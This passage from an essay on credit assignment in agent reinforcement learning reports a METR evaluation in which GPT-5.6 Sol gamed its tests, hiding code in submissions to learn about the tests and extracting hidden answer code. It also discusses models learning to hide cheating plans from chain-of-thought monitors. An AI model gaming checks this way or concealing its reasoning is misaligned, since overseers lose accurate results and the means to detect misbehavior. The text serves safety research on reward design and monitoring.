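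The experiment covers a single training update, which keeps the comparison clean but provides little evidence about a long run. Most rows also average only five repetitions. Per-turn credit did worse again on BFCL, by 0.036, but the form tested was crude. An accurate value function would reward the agent for retrieving the order, since that raises its chance of completing the exchange. Zhou and colleagues have shown that a bad allocation of credit is worse than an even one, which is a problem for many proposed methods but not for every possible one.

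### Signals from answers and from the environment

Researchers are working on ways to credit actions that leave no trace in a database. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes systems in which a language model judges each turn, and others that calculate rewards for each turn from the final result. Another approach uses a value function that is given information during training that the agent doesn't have.

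*TRACE* (2026) credits each turn for making the answer more likely. In its simplest form, the credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's likelihood after the turn to its likelihood before. Suppose a search raises that likelihood from 5% to 20%, a second search leaves it there, and opening a document raises it to 80%. The turns receive credits of 1.39, 0 and 1.39. The total depends only on the first and last likelihoods, so an agent can't increase it by adding useless searches. The first search rightly gets credit even though it changed only the agent's context. TRACE adds these credits to the ordinary GRPO reward.

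*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) needs neither step labels nor an answer key. It sorts the agent's own final answers into groups by meaning, credits turns according to how they change the support for these groups, and rewards the final turn based on the weight of its answer's group. But if most attempts share a misconception, their agreement could make a wrong answer look right.

Environments also return a good deal of text that a single reward ignores. Self-distillation uses it to produce a signal for every token. After an attempt, a copy of the policy reads the attempt together with the environment's feedback, such as an error message, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then moves the policy, which has not seen the feedback, towards the copy's probabilities. The signal for a token is roughly

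log(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

Suppose an agent enters a date as 07/10/2026 and the tool returns a message that dates must be written as 2026-10-07. If the model gave the first format a probability of 60% before seeing the message and 5% afterwards, the signal is −2.5. The probabilities of tokens unrelated to the date should barely change, so the correction applies mainly to the mistake, without anyone having to label it.

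This resembles the review that Karpathy thought reinforcement learning lacked. It also fits Sutton's view that an agent should learn from everything it senses, not only from its reward. How well the method works depends on what the model can infer from the feedback. A specific error message helps a lot, but after "task failed" the copy has to guess what went wrong, and training would build a confident wrong guess into the policy. Karpathy also warned Patel that models lose variety when they train on too much of their own output, which self-distillation would have to avoid over a long run.

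### When the final check is wrong

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can keep running.

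GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
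|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The test was an evaluation, not a training run, but training environments rely on similar checks. Training that rewarded the cheating would teach the policy to cheat more.

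Computed step credit would make this worse. If reading the hidden answer greatly raises the chance of passing the check, that step gets a large positive credit. TRACE's measure could reward it too, since finding the answer in a file raises the probability of the right answer more than almost any other action. Methods that score steps without human judgment carry over the checker's mistakes and attach them to particular actions.

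Someone has to specify that an agent may not open the answer file, even when doing so leads to success. This is a better reason to judge an agent's steps than the length of its tasks is. But it requires less than a full set of step labels, because the judge only has to identify forbidden actions and can leave the rest to the final reward.

### Grading actions without grading thoughts

An agent's record contains its actions and, usually, a chain of thought written before them. The chain of thought can reveal a plan to cheat. Lowering the reward whenever such a plan appears can train the policy either to give up the plan or to stop writing it down. In the second case, developers lose one of their best ways of noticing cheating.

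OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. They also recommend that graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment. These recommendations are compatible because a grader can see that an agent opened a forbidden file without reading its reasoning.

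METR likewise saw it as a good sign that OpenAI had refrained from training against the chain of thought. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and said it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehavior, since they might have learned to hide it.

The restriction rules out the method most directly derived from those of 2023, a PRM that scores a model's private reasoning line by line. It still allows scoring tool calls and checking a written proof that the model submits as its answer. Training can also still affect the reasoning indirectly, because under GRPO a penalty for an action also affects the reasoning that led to it. This effect is weaker and less specific than when a grader reads the reasoning.

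The rule has proved difficult to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders could read chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the accident had not made the models harder to monitor.

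The review also describes the graders OpenAI uses in training as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which inform the reward. So at least some of the reward comes from learned judges, not only from programs that check a result. Together with the guidelines, this description shows what OpenAI wants its graders to see and penalise.

It does not reveal how OpenAI divides the reward among an agent's turns, how much depends on the final result, or whether people label individual actions to train the graders. Karpathy told Patel that many labs were trying to use models to judge partial solutions, but that the labs are fairly closed and he did not know what they were currently doing. Leading developers may therefore already use step-level feedback to train agents, and this would not show up in the published experiments, most of which used models with 14 billion parameters or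 fewer.
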